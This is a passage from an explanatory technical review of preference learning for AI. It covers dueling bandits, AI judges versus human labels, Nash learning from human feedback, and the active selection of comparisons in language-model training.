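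| Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from people | 0 | 0.0124 | 0.0124 | 11 points |
| 50 from people | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 7 points |
| 10,000 from the AI judge | 0.0100 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 | 10 points |

The 10,000 AI answers give an estimate about as accurate as 25 human answers would, so they are better than 20 human answers but worse than 50. A million AI answers would do no better, because extra answers reduce the variance but not the bias. The AI answers would also make the company almost certain that people prefer B, which is wrong.

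### Correcting the bias with a small human sample

The company can combine the two sources as follows:

1. Ask the AI judge about all 10,000 prompts.
2. Choose 50 of those prompts at random and ask people about them too.
3. On those 50, subtract the AI judge's rate of choosing A from the people's rate.
4. Add the difference to the AI judge's rate on all 10,000.

If people choose A on 28 of the 50 prompts and the AI judge on 23, the difference is 10 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 45% + 10% = 55%. If the 50 prompts are a random sample, the correction removes the bias on average, however large it is.

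The improvement over the human sample alone depends on how often the AI judge and the people agree on individual prompts. At 80% agreement, the variance of the corrected estimate is 0.0038, so the 50 human answers count as much as 65. At 90%, they count as much as 136. At 70%, they count as only 43, because the AI answers add more noise than they remove. Giving the AI answers less than full weight in the correction avoids that loss, and at 80% agreement it makes the 50 human answers count as about 80 instead of 65. If people's own inconsistency keeps agreement near 80%, an AI judge can reduce the number of human answers needed by perhaps a quarter to a third, but it can't replace them entirely.

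In a dueling bandit, the bias can also differ from pair to pair. An AI judge biased toward long responses will be most wrong about pairs that differ most in length. Collecting human judgments for every pair would bring back the problem of having too many pairs to sample. Applying one correction to all pairs assumes that they share the same bias. When a language model scores IPEA-HF's dependency weights, the weights depend on a similarly untested judgment about which pairs are alike.

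### When people's answers are faulty

Random mistakes by people only slow learning down. If a person answers at random one time in ten, every option's margin above or below a 50% win rate shrinks by a tenth, and an algorithm needs about 23% more comparisons to tell which of two closely matched options is better. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can change which option appears to win.

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies mistakes that shrink as people become more familiar with the options. The options vary continuously in d dimensions, like the amounts of d ingredients in a recipe, and the score has a single peak. In round t, the person may misjudge the gap between two scores by up to a constant times t^(ρ−1), in whatever direction does the most damage. When ρ = 1, the mistakes need not shrink, and with a smaller ρ they shrink faster.

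Regret is then at least of order d × max(√T, T^ρ). With T = 10,000 and ignoring constants, that is 100d at ρ = 0.5 and 1,000d at ρ = 0.75. Mistakes with ρ at or below 0.5 fade quickly enough that they don't change the rate. Cheng and colleagues point out that above ρ = 0.5, the bound has the same form as earlier bounds for mistakes that need not fade, although those covered different settings. The total amount of error seems to be what matters, and knowing that the mistakes will fade doesn't help.

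The RoSMID algorithm moves towards better options in small steps and matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, but it needs the value of ρ in advance. This creates a trade-off between efficiency and robustness, because the regret guarantee no longer holds if ρ is set too low and becomes weaker if ρ is set higher than necessary. At T = 10,000, setting ρ to 0.75 when 0.5 would do makes the guaranteed regret ten times as large.

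But people's mistakes may not fade if they have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially on questions of values. It found that inconsistent answers in two datasets of human feedback on AI responses leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

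The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because the people removed may also have held different values. But if human answers are systematically biased, so is the small human sample in the chatbot example, and using it to correct the AI judge would spread that bias to all 10,000 prompts.

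## What did experiments comparing the approaches find?

In simulations, plain dueling bandits did better than parametric ones when there were few options and many answers, and worse when there were many options and few answers. Sharing answers between related pairs improved on the plain methods in both cases. These results roughly match the theory, but nearly all the users were simulated, and several tests favored one approach from the start.

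### Seven algorithms on five problems

Wang and colleagues, who developed IPEA-HF, ran the most direct comparison. They tested two plain algorithms (RUCB and Double Thompson Sampling), three parametric ones that fit a linear Bradley-Terry model (MaxInP, CoLSTIM and VACDB), and augmented versions of the two plain algorithms that used IPEA-HF to share answers. They ran each algorithm ten times on each problem, with different random seeds.

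| Test | Options | Source of the answers | Features | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 | Rankings by 5,000 customers | 7 | 2,000 |
| Cars | 10 | Rankings by 60 people | 4 | 2,000 |
| DTLZ2 and DTLZ7 | 100 | Invented scores | 13 | 200 |
| AI responses | 20 for each of 5 prompts | A reward model's scores | 768 | 2,000 |

For sushi and cars, the preference matrix came from people's rankings of all ten items. For example, the probability that fatty tuna beats sea eel is the share of customers who ranked fatty tuna higher. A simulated user then answered each question at random, using the probabilities in the matrix.

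DTLZ2 and DTLZ7 are standard test problems for designs with several conflicting goals. For each problem, Wang and colleagues took 100 candidate designs and picked one at random as the user's favourite. The other designs' scores fell along a bell curve with distance from the favourite. A logistic function then converted the differences between scores into win probabilities.

In the last test, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 20 responses to each of five prompts. A reward model based on GPT-2 scored the responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula converted these scores into win probabilities. Each response's features were 768 numbers that another language model computed from its text.

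On sushi and cars, both plain algorithms had lower regret than all three parametric ones, and the augmented versions had lower regret still. VACDB's regret kept rising steadily, which suggests it had settled on the wrong item. With 100 designs and 200 questions, the parametric algorithms did better than the plain ones. The augmented versions also improved on the plain ones, but Wang and colleagues credit them with a better balance between low regret and varied questions, not with the lowest regret. On the AI responses, Double Thompson Sampling and its augmented version did best.

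The paper shows regret only in plots, so these differences are hard to quantify. The shaded bands extend half a standard deviation either side of the average. For ten runs, that is roughly an 85% confidence interval for the average, so small gaps between the curves may be due to chance.

### Which pairs did the algorithms ask about?

Wang and colleagues also counted how many different pairs each algorithm asked about. The table shows the results for 2,000 questions on DTLZ7. The last column, calculated from the entropies in the paper, shows how many pairs would give the same spread if the algorithm had divided its questions equally among them.

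| Algorithm | Different pairs | Equivalent number of equally used pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 1,668 | 1,570 |
| RUCB | 1,650 | 1,540 |
| Augmented Thompson sampling | 1,568 | 1,440 |
| Augmented RUCB | 875 | 620 |
| VACDB | 484 | 17 |
| CoLSTIM | 171 | 62 |
| MaxInP | 89 | 52 |

The 2,000 questions must be the total across all ten runs of 200, because VACDB queried one pair roughly 900 times, which is impossible in a single run.

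RUCB's wide spread shows that it was still choosing pairs almost at random after 200 questions, since 2,000 random draws from the 4,950 pairs would give about 1,645 different ones. This is inefficient because a random pair includes the favourite design only once in 50 questions on average, or four times per run. Most of the other questions compare two designs far from the favourite, which have nearly equal scores, so the answers are close to coin tosses. Augmented Thompson sampling had hardly narrowed its choices either.

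MaxInP used few pairs for a different reason. It chooses pairs by an uncertainty that depends largely on the features, which were the same in all ten runs, so it probably kept choosing the same very dissimilar designs.

Wang and colleagues interpret the narrow focus of CoLSTIM and VACDB as a lack of exploration. An algorithm that has found good designs should also focus narrowly, because showing those designs repeatedly keeps regret low. Pair counts alone therefore cannot be used to tell whether an algorithm has succeeded or is stuck. That would require the share of runs in which each algorithm finally identified the favourite, which the paper does not report.

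### Was the reward model to blame?

The tests differed in both the type of preferences and the number of answers per pair. The sushi and car tests used real preferences and an average of 44 answers per pair, while the design problems used logistic preferences and one answer for every 25 pairs. The parametric algorithms may have lost on sushi because their model was wrong, or because the plain algorithms had enough answers to manage without a model.

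Wang and colleagues blame misspecification, made worse by features that mix categories with quantities. This is plausible, but the problem may be with the linear score rather than with scores in general. One sushi feature codes the kind of ingredient from 0 (blue-skinned fish) to 11 (vegetables). A linear score treats this code as a quantity unless it is converted first, and Wang and colleagues don't mention converting it. IPEA-HF measured similarity with Gower distance, which handles categories properly.

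Wang and colleagues' experiments did not include a Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each item, which would need only nine free parameters and no features. If such a model had done as well as RUCB on sushi, that would have shown that the features were at fault.

The plain and augmented algorithms also had better-chosen settings than the parametric ones, which ran with the defaults in VACDB's published code. For the plain and augmented algorithms, Wang and colleagues tried α values of 0.1, 0.51 and 0.8 on the same sushi and car data used in the comparison. They used 0.1, which is too low for RUCB's guarantee to apply. Both versions of RUCB were sensitive to α. Judging by the scales of the plots, augmented RUCB with a larger α apparently did worse on cars than any algorithm in the main comparison. But tuning cannot explain the whole result, because Double Thompson Sampling hardly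 depends on α and also beat the parametric algorithms.

The parametric algorithms probably did poorly in the response test because the features did not simplify the learning problem. The differences between 20 responses span at most 19 directions, so the model was as flexible as one with a separate score for each response. If the confidence bounds widen with the square root of the number of features, as the theory prescribes, 768 features make them about six times as wide as 19 would, which would cause far too much exploration. Misspecification cannot explain the poor results, because the simulated preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and a linear score with 768 features can normally reproduce any scores for 20 responses.

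The test also didn't include neural dueling bandits, although its set-up partly follows the paper that introduced them. They would have been a more suitable parametric method to compare against for text.

### How much did the augmentation prove?

The augmented algorithms beat their plain counterparts in every test, but each time they had information that the plain ones lacked or could not use. In the design problems, a design's score depended on its distance from the favourite, and IPEA-HF calculated similarity mostly from the same measurements. Neighbouring designs therefore had similar scores by construction, which is when sharing answers between them works best.

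For sushi and cars, GPT-3.5-Turbo was prompted to use its own experience as well as the listed features, so its dependency weights may reflect general knowledge of which sushi or cars people like. In the response test, the augmented algorithms could use answers about one prompt to learn about similar prompts, while the others had to learn about each of the five prompts separately. A single parametric model covering all five prompts could have done the same as the augmented algorithms.

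The results suggest that sharing answers can help even when the method is biased, as IPEA-HF is when it counts related wins in full. They do not show how well IPEA-HF would learn one person's taste, because the sushi and car matrices combine many people's preferences. A simulated user who answers from them behaves like a different randomly chosen customer each time. The rankings could have been used to test individual customers, with each simulated user answering from one person's list.

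### Other simulations

Parametric methods mostly did better in earlier tests, because the simulated preferences came from scores. Saha and Gopalan compared MaxInP and their staged algorithm, Sta'D, with RUCB and two other methods on 50 options with ten features, and RUCB had the highest regret. When they increased the number of options, regret barely changed for MaxInP and Sta'D but rose sharply for RUCB. Adding features made the parametric methods worse but hardly affected RUCB. Both results match the theory. RUCB also did worst with three curved score functions, where they replaced the linear fit with a Gaussian process.

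Bengs and colleagues also used 50 options and ten features, but drew new features in every round. Option 7 in one round was therefore unrelated to option 7 in the next, which made a table of past results useless. As expected, Double Thompson Sampling was hardly distinguishable from random choice, and even MaxInP did only slightly better. The test is little evidence of how the plain approach performs when options stay the same. It does provide some evidence about the effect of using the wrong curve. When the simulated noise had five times the variance that CoLSTIM assumed, CoLSTIM did slightly worse than before but still had the lowest regret.

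In one simulation, Wu and colleagues used crowd workers' comparisons of 100 historical events and ran each algorithm for a million rounds. Their parametric method had lower Borda regret than algorithms that ignored features. However, they drew the simulated answers from a parametric model fitted to the workers' answers, which removed any misspecification.

### Recorded human judgments

The best evidence from real people comes from finding the best of several text-generating systems. In *Active Evaluation*, Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) tested 13 dueling bandit algorithms on 13 collections of human judgments covering translation, grammar correction, paraphrasing, summaries and descriptions of data. They counted how many judgments each algorithm needed before it named the right system in at least 190 of 200 runs. The table shows results for five of the collections. Its parametric method is the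 Plackett-Luce algorithm, which uses no features and sorts the options by repeated comparisons.

| Collection | Systems | Random pairs | Plackett-Luce | Beat the Mean | RUCB | RMED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish–English translation | 9 | 19,479 | 7,011 | 32,010 | 3,125 | 2,028 |
| Summaries | 11 | 5,893 | 3,871 | 2,038 | 1,647 | 1,162 |
| Grammar correction (CoNLL-2014) | 13 | 61,369 | 5,682 | over 1 million | 19,024 | 9,364 |
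| Descriptions of data | 16 | 65,739 | 60,031 | 2,541 | 10,924 | 3,753 |
| Paraphrases | 28 | 825,211 | over 1 million | 10,175 | 41,149 | 24,132 |

RUCB and RMED each needed fewer answers than the Plackett-Luce algorithm on all 13 collections except CoNLL-2014. This is consistent with Heckel and colleagues' finding that assuming scores without features saves few comparisons. But the Plackett-Luce algorithm needed more answers than random pairs on four collections, so its sorting procedure may also be wasteful. Double Thompson Sampling, which also assumes no scores, beat the Plackett-Luce algorithm on only eight. The choice of algorithm seems to matter at least as much as whether it assumes scores.

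Beat the Mean, which assumes a consistent ranking but not scores, shows more clearly how an assumption can help or hurt. It needed the fewest answers of all 13 algorithms on paraphrases and descriptions of data, but a million answers were not enough on three other collections.

Mohankumar and Khapra also tested augmentation in which software answers some of the comparisons. They call these methods "model-based", although the methods do not fit a reward model to the new answers. The most effective version used a language model trained to predict human judgments. It dropped systems that were clearly worse according to the predictions, and asked people only about comparisons where the predictions were uncertain. Adding it to RMED reduced the number of human answers needed by about 90% on average, and from 3,753 to 40 for descriptions of data.

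Those figures leave out the judgments used to train the predictor. For descriptions of data, training used about 11,000 judgments, roughly three times as many as the method saved, so the method reduces the total work only if those judgments already exist or will be useful again. Poor predictions can also increase the number of human answers needed. With BLEU, an old measure of how many word sequences two texts share, some collections needed more answers than with RMED alone. For summaries, every existing measure the researchers tried predicted people's choices worse than chance, so they left that collection out of the augmentation tests.

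The experiments used recorded judgments, so they didn't test how the algorithms perform when a person gets tired or changes their mind. A brief search found no test in which live users answered questions from both plain and parametric dueling bandits.

### A test that would separate the approaches

A better test would use the same options and the same kind of participants for every method. For example, each participant could answer questions about 100 dishes, chosen by a randomly assigned algorithm. The algorithm would output its best guess after 10, 20, 50 and 100 questions. At the end, the participant would compare these guesses with those other algorithms make from the same answers, without knowing which algorithm made each one. Repeating the test with ten of the dishes would show the effect of the number of options without changing where the preferences come from.

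The test should include a plain algorithm with no reward model, a Bradley-Terry model with one score per dish, and another Bradley-Terry model that uses features. If a reward model is wrong in a way that matters, its error should fall quickly at first and then level off, while the plain algorithm's error keeps falling and eventually becomes lower. If only the model with features levels off, the features are the problem. If both models level off, the problem is more likely to be the assumption that each dish has a single score.

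The augmented method needs a control with the same dependency weights shuffled among the pairs. If shuffled weights work just as well, the annotator's judgments about which pairs are related do not improve the method's performance.

No single participant will answer enough questions for a plain algorithm to learn preferences for 4,950 pairs. The long-run part of the comparison would therefore need to sample recorded answers from many people directly, rather than generate answers from a model fitted to that data.

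## Can a reward function be avoided when the options cannot be listed?

A reward function can be avoided, but researchers then have to learn or assume something else in its place. There are too many options to keep a table of every pair. A language model that picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can write 2.5 billion two-token responses, and a robot's behaviour is a sequence of actions. Researchers have tried training a network to predict the winner of any pair, using such predictions to choose the next question, and running a separate dueling bandit in every situation a robot can meet.

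### A game in place of a score

When preferences form a cycle, there may be no single best response, but there is still a von Neumann winner, a lottery over responses that no single response beats more than half the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give an example of such a cycle in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose 30% of people always prefer response Y to X, 35% always prefer X to Z, and 35% always prefer Z to Y, and each group chooses at random in the other two comparisons. Y then beats X 65% of the time, X beats Z 67.5% of the time, and Z beats Y 67.5% of the time.

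In a game version of this problem, two players each name a response without knowing the other's choice, and the player whose response a person prefers wins. A player who always names X will lose 65% of the time to an opponent who names Y. Choosing all three equally often is safer, but an opponent who names X still wins 50.8% of the time. The solution is a lottery over the three responses against which each response wins exactly half the time. In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin above 0.5 in the match between the other two. The margins are 0.15 for Y over X and 0.175 for the other two matches, so Z gets 30% and X and Y get 35% each. X's chance of winning against this lottery is 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.675, which is 0.5.

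When both players use the lottery, neither can gain by switching, so it is a *Nash equilibrium*. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to evenly spread comparisons scores X slightly above the other options. A language model trained to maximise that reward, with no penalty for drifting from its starting point, would always produce X, although 65% of people prefer Y to X. If the groups were 36%, 32% and 32% of the population, the model would always produce Y instead, while the lottery's probabilities would change by only a few percentage points.

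Munos and colleagues argue that the lottery better reflects the diversity of preferences. It is more stable, but it does not depend on who is asking, so people in the first group would still get X about a third of the time, even though they always prefer Y to it.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the preference matrix with a general preference model, a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. The model can start as a language model prompted to choose between "answer 1" and "answer 2", which is then trained on human comparisons. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions would not depend on which pairs people had compared, whereas Bradley-Terry scores would. The model will still be less accurate on pairs unlike those it was trained on when data is limited.

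A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. The goal of Nash learning is to find the policy whose worst win rate against any other policy is as high as possible. This is a game between two policies, and a penalty of strength τ on each for drifting from a reference model makes the equilibrium unique. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this equilibrium a regularised von Neumann winner.

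The algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Form an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference model. The mixture multiplies their probabilities, each raised to a power, and rescales the result.
2. For each response, compute its chance of beating a response drawn from the opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for that response by exp(η × that chance), where η is the step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the new policy.

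Suppose the reference model, which is also the starting policy, produces X 60% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10%. Y wins 57% of its comparisons against responses drawn from this mix, mainly because it beats X. With η = 1, one step raises Y's share to 32% and lowers X's to 58%.

As Y becomes more common, Z starts to win, and then X does. A policy trained only against itself can therefore circle the equilibrium without reaching it. In many older methods, only the average of all past policies converges. For language models, using that average would mean storing and running every past version, which *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) describes as an enormous overhead. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD's latest policy converges. After T steps, its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound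 falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The proof assumes that the responses can be listed and the win rates are known exactly, so it does not cover neural networks.

The version for language models samples one response from the current policy and one from an opponent, then replaces the reward with the predicted chance that the first response wins, minus one half. Training still uses a number for each response, but this number is a kind of Borda score measured against a changing opponent, so no fixed score has to explain every comparison.

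Munos and colleagues tested this on summarising text, with PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat a model trained with a reward model 59.8% of the time. Five versions with other mixing weights won between 28% and 56% of the time, and a version trained purely against itself won 48.9%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview, cites the 59.8% figure, but that figure is weak evidence that Nash learning is better. It comes from the best of several settings, and Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because the two methods relied on different learned models of preferences.

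### Later Nash methods

*Unregularized Linear Convergence* shows that the drift penalty isn't always necessary. Without it, the paper's algorithm still approaches an equilibrium exponentially fast if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The X, Y, Z cycle meets this condition. The condition fails whenever one response beats all the others, because the equilibrium then puts all its probability on that response.

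A more serious problem is that a policy learns only about responses it already tends to write. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can make INPO, an earlier iterative method, extremely slow when the drift penalty is weak. The paper's formula implies that, with a penalty strength of 0.01, INPO can have a 90% chance of still being far from equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples. At a strength of 0.1, the formula does not guarantee any delay. The proposed remedy is to train a second policy to find opponents that the first has learned little about. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a practical version of this method did better than the reward-based and Nash methods in the comparison, using the same amount of computation.

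Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from 2024, follows the theory less closely than its name suggests. In each round of the practical version, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and an AI annotator rates them along with a response from a stronger model. The language model then trains on pairs with clearly different ratings, using the DPO loss. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, built their own version and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. Three rounds raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

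These gains are large, but they give little evidence about whether dropping the reward function helped. The annotator rates each response separately, and a single set of ratings cannot represent cyclic preferences. GPT-4o supplied the ratings and the stronger responses and also judged the results, which may have favoured models trained on its output. In separate runs, leaving out the stronger responses lowered performance by 6 to 10 percentage points, so some of the improvement probably comes from copying a better model. Tsai and colleagues ran each experiment once and acknowledge that the theory's guarantees do not apply to the practical version.

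### Choosing questions with a min-max rule

Most analyses of Nash learning take the preference model as given, but a contextual dueling bandit has to learn the preferences from its own questions, while people see the options it is testing. One way to approach the von Neumann winner is to run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks one option, and the copy whose option wins gets the reward. Dudík and colleagues extended this idea to policies that react to context. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that the computation this requires grows in proportion to the number of policies, which is usually too large for the method to be practical.

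Saha and Krishnamurthy replaced the list of policies with a function that predicts preferences. They measure performance by *best-response regret*, the average margin by which an imaginary opponent's best option beats the algorithm's lottery in each round. The opponent knows the true preferences and the lottery, but not which options the lottery will draw. Always showing X in the earlier cycle gives a regret of 0.15 per round, because the opponent can name Y. The equilibrium lottery has zero regret. If the opponent could see the draw first, it could often name a better option, and regret would keep growing at a constant rate.

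Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, works like this:

1. Observe the context and predict every option's margin against every other, on a scale from −1 to 1.
2. Find a lottery q such that, for each of the K options, (predicted margin of option i against the lottery) + 2/(γ q(i)) is at most 5K/γ.
3. Draw two options independently from the lottery, show them, and add the answer to the data for the prediction function.

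The constant γ is larger for longer runs. With ten options and γ = 1,000, the limit 5K/γ is 0.05, so the algorithm never predicts that an option beats its lottery more than 52.5% of the time. The second term forces exploration because it becomes very large when an option's probability is tiny. An option that ties with the lottery must get a probability of at least 4%, compared with 0.44% for one with a predicted win rate of 30%.

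The guarantee requires *online regression*, a procedure whose predictions stay accurate even if an adversary chooses the questions. Such procedures exist for linear functions but are often impractical for complicated ones. The algorithm in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) needs only *offline regression*, which fits a function to the answers collected so far, as ordinary machine-learning software does. This algorithm also chooses its lottery by solving a min-max problem, with an added regularisation term.

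For K options, Saha and Schapire prove that best-response regret is of order K√T, ignoring logarithms, for arbitrary preference relations. For a continuous range of options, such as the amounts of ingredients in a recipe, it is of order √(dT), where d is the dimension. This is lower than the d√T limit that Bengs and colleagues proved for linear scores, but the two rates are probably not directly comparable, because Saha and Schapire treat the accuracy of the regression as a separate quantity. They report much lower regret than existing methods in their experiments. They suggest fine-tuning language models as an application, although text does not vary along a few continuous dimensions as a recipe does.

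### Learning a robot's behaviour backwards

Comparing whole sequences of actions doesn't show which action made the difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) solves this by starting at the last step and working backward. Its algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), treats each *state* (a situation the robot can be in at a given step) as a small dueling bandit whose options are the available actions.

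1. Begin with the last step. During the earlier steps, choose actions that lead to rarely visited states, so that every state gets enough visits.
2. In each state, use a version of RUCB to pick two actions.
3. Run a batch of M attempts with one action and M with the other. After that action, follow the best actions already found for later steps.
4. Ask a person which batch was better on average, and record the answer as one duel.
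5. When every state has an action whose lower confidence bound against each alternative is at least 1/2, fix those actions and move back one step.

Suppose a robot carries a cup across a kitchen and puts it down. BSAD first learns how to put the cup down from each position. When a person later compares two ways of carrying the cup, the robot puts it down equally well both times, so the person's answer reflects how the cup was carried.

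Batches are necessary because the action with the higher average reward can lose most single comparisons. Zhang, Wei and Ying give an example in which one action is a gamble and the other is safe. Suppose the gamble earns 10 one time in ten and 0.9 otherwise, for an average of 1.81, while the safe action always earns 1. The gamble's chance of winning a comparison depends on the size of the batches:

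| Attempts in each batch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the gamble's batch is better | 10% | 19% | 34% | 52% | 65% | 88% |

With fewer than seven attempts per batch, the dueling bandit would settle on the safe action. In general, the best action is sure to be the Condorcet winner once the number of attempts per batch, M, is of order D²/Δ², where D is the largest possible reward and Δ is the smallest gap in average reward between the best action and any other.

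This example also shows that the methods have different goals. Nash learning with single comparisons would choose the safe action, because people prefer its result 90% of the time. That choice is wrong under BSAD's objective, which is the highest average reward. Munos and colleagues note that maximising reward and winning comparisons can conflict even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

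With probability close to 1 − δ, BSAD finds the best policy within a number of attempts of order

S A³ H³ M ln(1/δ) / (gap × reach)²,

ignoring other logarithms. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. The gap is the smallest margin, above one half, by which a batch from the best action beats a batch from another. The reach is the probability of getting to the hardest state under the policy most likely to get there. If the robot can reach some state in only 1% of attempts, dividing by the squared reach multiplies the bound by 10,000.

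Zhang, Wei and Ying conclude that learning from comparisons is almost no harder than learning from rewards, apart from factors that depend on the numbers of actions and steps, but those factors can be large. Their bound grows with A³, where A is the number of actions, while a comparable bound for learning from rewards grows with A, a 100-fold difference for ten actions.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Some fixed rule must be best in every state and at every step, and the person must always identify the batch with the higher average reward. BSAD is model-free in the reinforcement-learning sense, and it never estimates a reward. But it assumes that a reward exists and determines every answer, so the guarantee does not cover cyclic preferences. Comparing two batches of 20 attempts to give one answer would also be tiring, though Zhang, Wei and Ying argue that moderate batches are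 not much harder to judge than single attempts.

The experiment used a two-step problem based on the gamble. BSAD learned about as well as a standard method that had access to the rewards, and took 0.17 seconds, compared with 4.6 and 5.9 seconds for two methods that infer a reward. With batches of two or four, it settled on the wrong policy, as expected from the table. The experiment is too small to show how BSAD would perform on a real robot. BSAD cannot train a language model as it stands, because every different beginning of a response would be a separate state with its own duels.

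### What a pairwise predictor costs

A preference model has to learn how responses interact, whereas a reward model only has to learn one number for each response. A preference model also takes more computation to use. To rank 64 responses, a reward model computes 64 scores, but a preference model may have to evaluate 2,016 pairs. Comparing each response with a few fixed opponents takes less computation, but the resulting win rates are themselves scores, and they depend on the choice of opponents. Developers also need a score for each response to filter training data or track quality over time, and a preference model does not provide one.

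A preference model can also be wrong. Zhang, Wei and Ying criticise reward models for overfitting and for failing on cases unlike their training data, but a preference network learns from the same kind of limited data and can fail in the same ways. Its output may also depend on the order of the two responses, so that the predicted probabilities for the two orders do not add up to 1. Saha and Krishnamurthy write that best-response regret unavoidably grows in proportion to T if the true preferences lie outside the class of functions the algorithm can learn.

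Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce the cost of pairwise prediction by giving each response a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, each response has two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

a(i) b(j) − b(i) a(j).

Swapping the responses only changes the sign, so the predictions for the two orders always agree. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a(i) − a(j), which is the Bradley-Terry model. If a and b can both vary, the model can represent a cycle. For example, if the points (a, b) for three responses are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.68, each response beats the next 60% of the time. The network processes each response only once, as a reward model does, and simple arithmetic then gives the prediction for any pair.

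On a test set of cyclic preferences, this model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing. It also did consistently better on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses. But describing each response with a short list of numbers also restricts which preferences the model can represent. With two numbers per response, a set of 100 responses has only 200 numbers to represent preferences over 4,950 pairs. Reproducing every possible preference matrix takes about as many numbers per response as there are responses.

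### The case for keeping the reward model

If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the response with the highest score beats every other response, so without a drift penalty it is also the Nash equilibrium. Reward modeling and Nash learning then have the same target, but reward modeling reaches it with less computation and a simpler training problem. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that the min-max problem in Nash learning needs more conservative updates to converge. Nash learning is worth the extra work only if cycles or other departures from the Bradley-Terry model change which response should win, and the Chatbot Arena votes showed little sign of that for whole language models.

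Published results do not show a clear advantage for Nash methods either. Tsai and colleagues cite AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates of 44.7% for SimPO, a relative of DPO that keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and 42.6% for INPO, a Nash method. Both started from versions of Llama 3 8B, but SimPO's version had already received more training, so the difference does not show that the Bradley-Terry assumption is better. A fair test would give both methods the same starting model and comparisons, and would include prompts on which people's preferences are known to form cycles.

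## Does choosing the comparisons save human labels in training language models?

In some tests, choosing the comparisons has cut the number of labels (answers to single comparisons) by half or more. But few of those labels came from people, because a reward model or another language model usually answered instead. The savings also depend on the baseline, and one controlled experiment found that random pairs worked just as well.

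### How the selection works

A dueling bandit for language models treats the prompt as the context and the possible responses as the options. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a system built at Google DeepMind that repeats these steps:

1. A language model with 9 billion parameters writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. A reward model scores every response 100 times, using 100 small networks on top of one large shared network. The small networks start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree where there is little data.
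3. For each prompt, the algorithm picks the pair of responses for which the 100 predicted win probabilities vary most, and asks which is better.
4. The answers update the reward model, which then trains the language model.

One prompt was a request to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." Labeling the first pair would teach the model almost nothing, because both responses mean the same thing.

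Most systems of this kind keep the reward model and take from dueling bandits only the rule for choosing comparisons. The reward model's uncertainty determines which comparisons to request, and its scores let the language model learn from responses that nobody has judged. Others use DPO, which also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Asghari and colleagues tried training without a reward model and could not make it competitive. The savings in this setting are therefore weak evidence about dueling bandits that make no parametric assumption.

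### Early attempts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from comparisons of short clips. Their algorithm chose the pairs of clips on which several reward models' predictions differed most. Choosing pairs at random instead made results worse on some tasks and better on others. The labels in that test came from each task's built-in reward, not from people.

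*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) applied double Thompson sampling to language models and reported high performance with "far fewer queries" than without deliberate exploration. A large reward model supplied the labels in place of people. The language model stayed fixed, and the improvement came from using a second reward model, learned from those labels, to pick the best of several responses.

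Two other projects also chose which prompts to ask about. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (first released in 2023), favoured prompts where the best response was most uncertain. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, skipped questions whose answers the model could already predict confidently and trained on its predictions. Their method matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels, which came from GPT-4. Asghari and colleagues say this earlier literature achieved gains of two to five times.

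### Should the algorithm ask about close matches?

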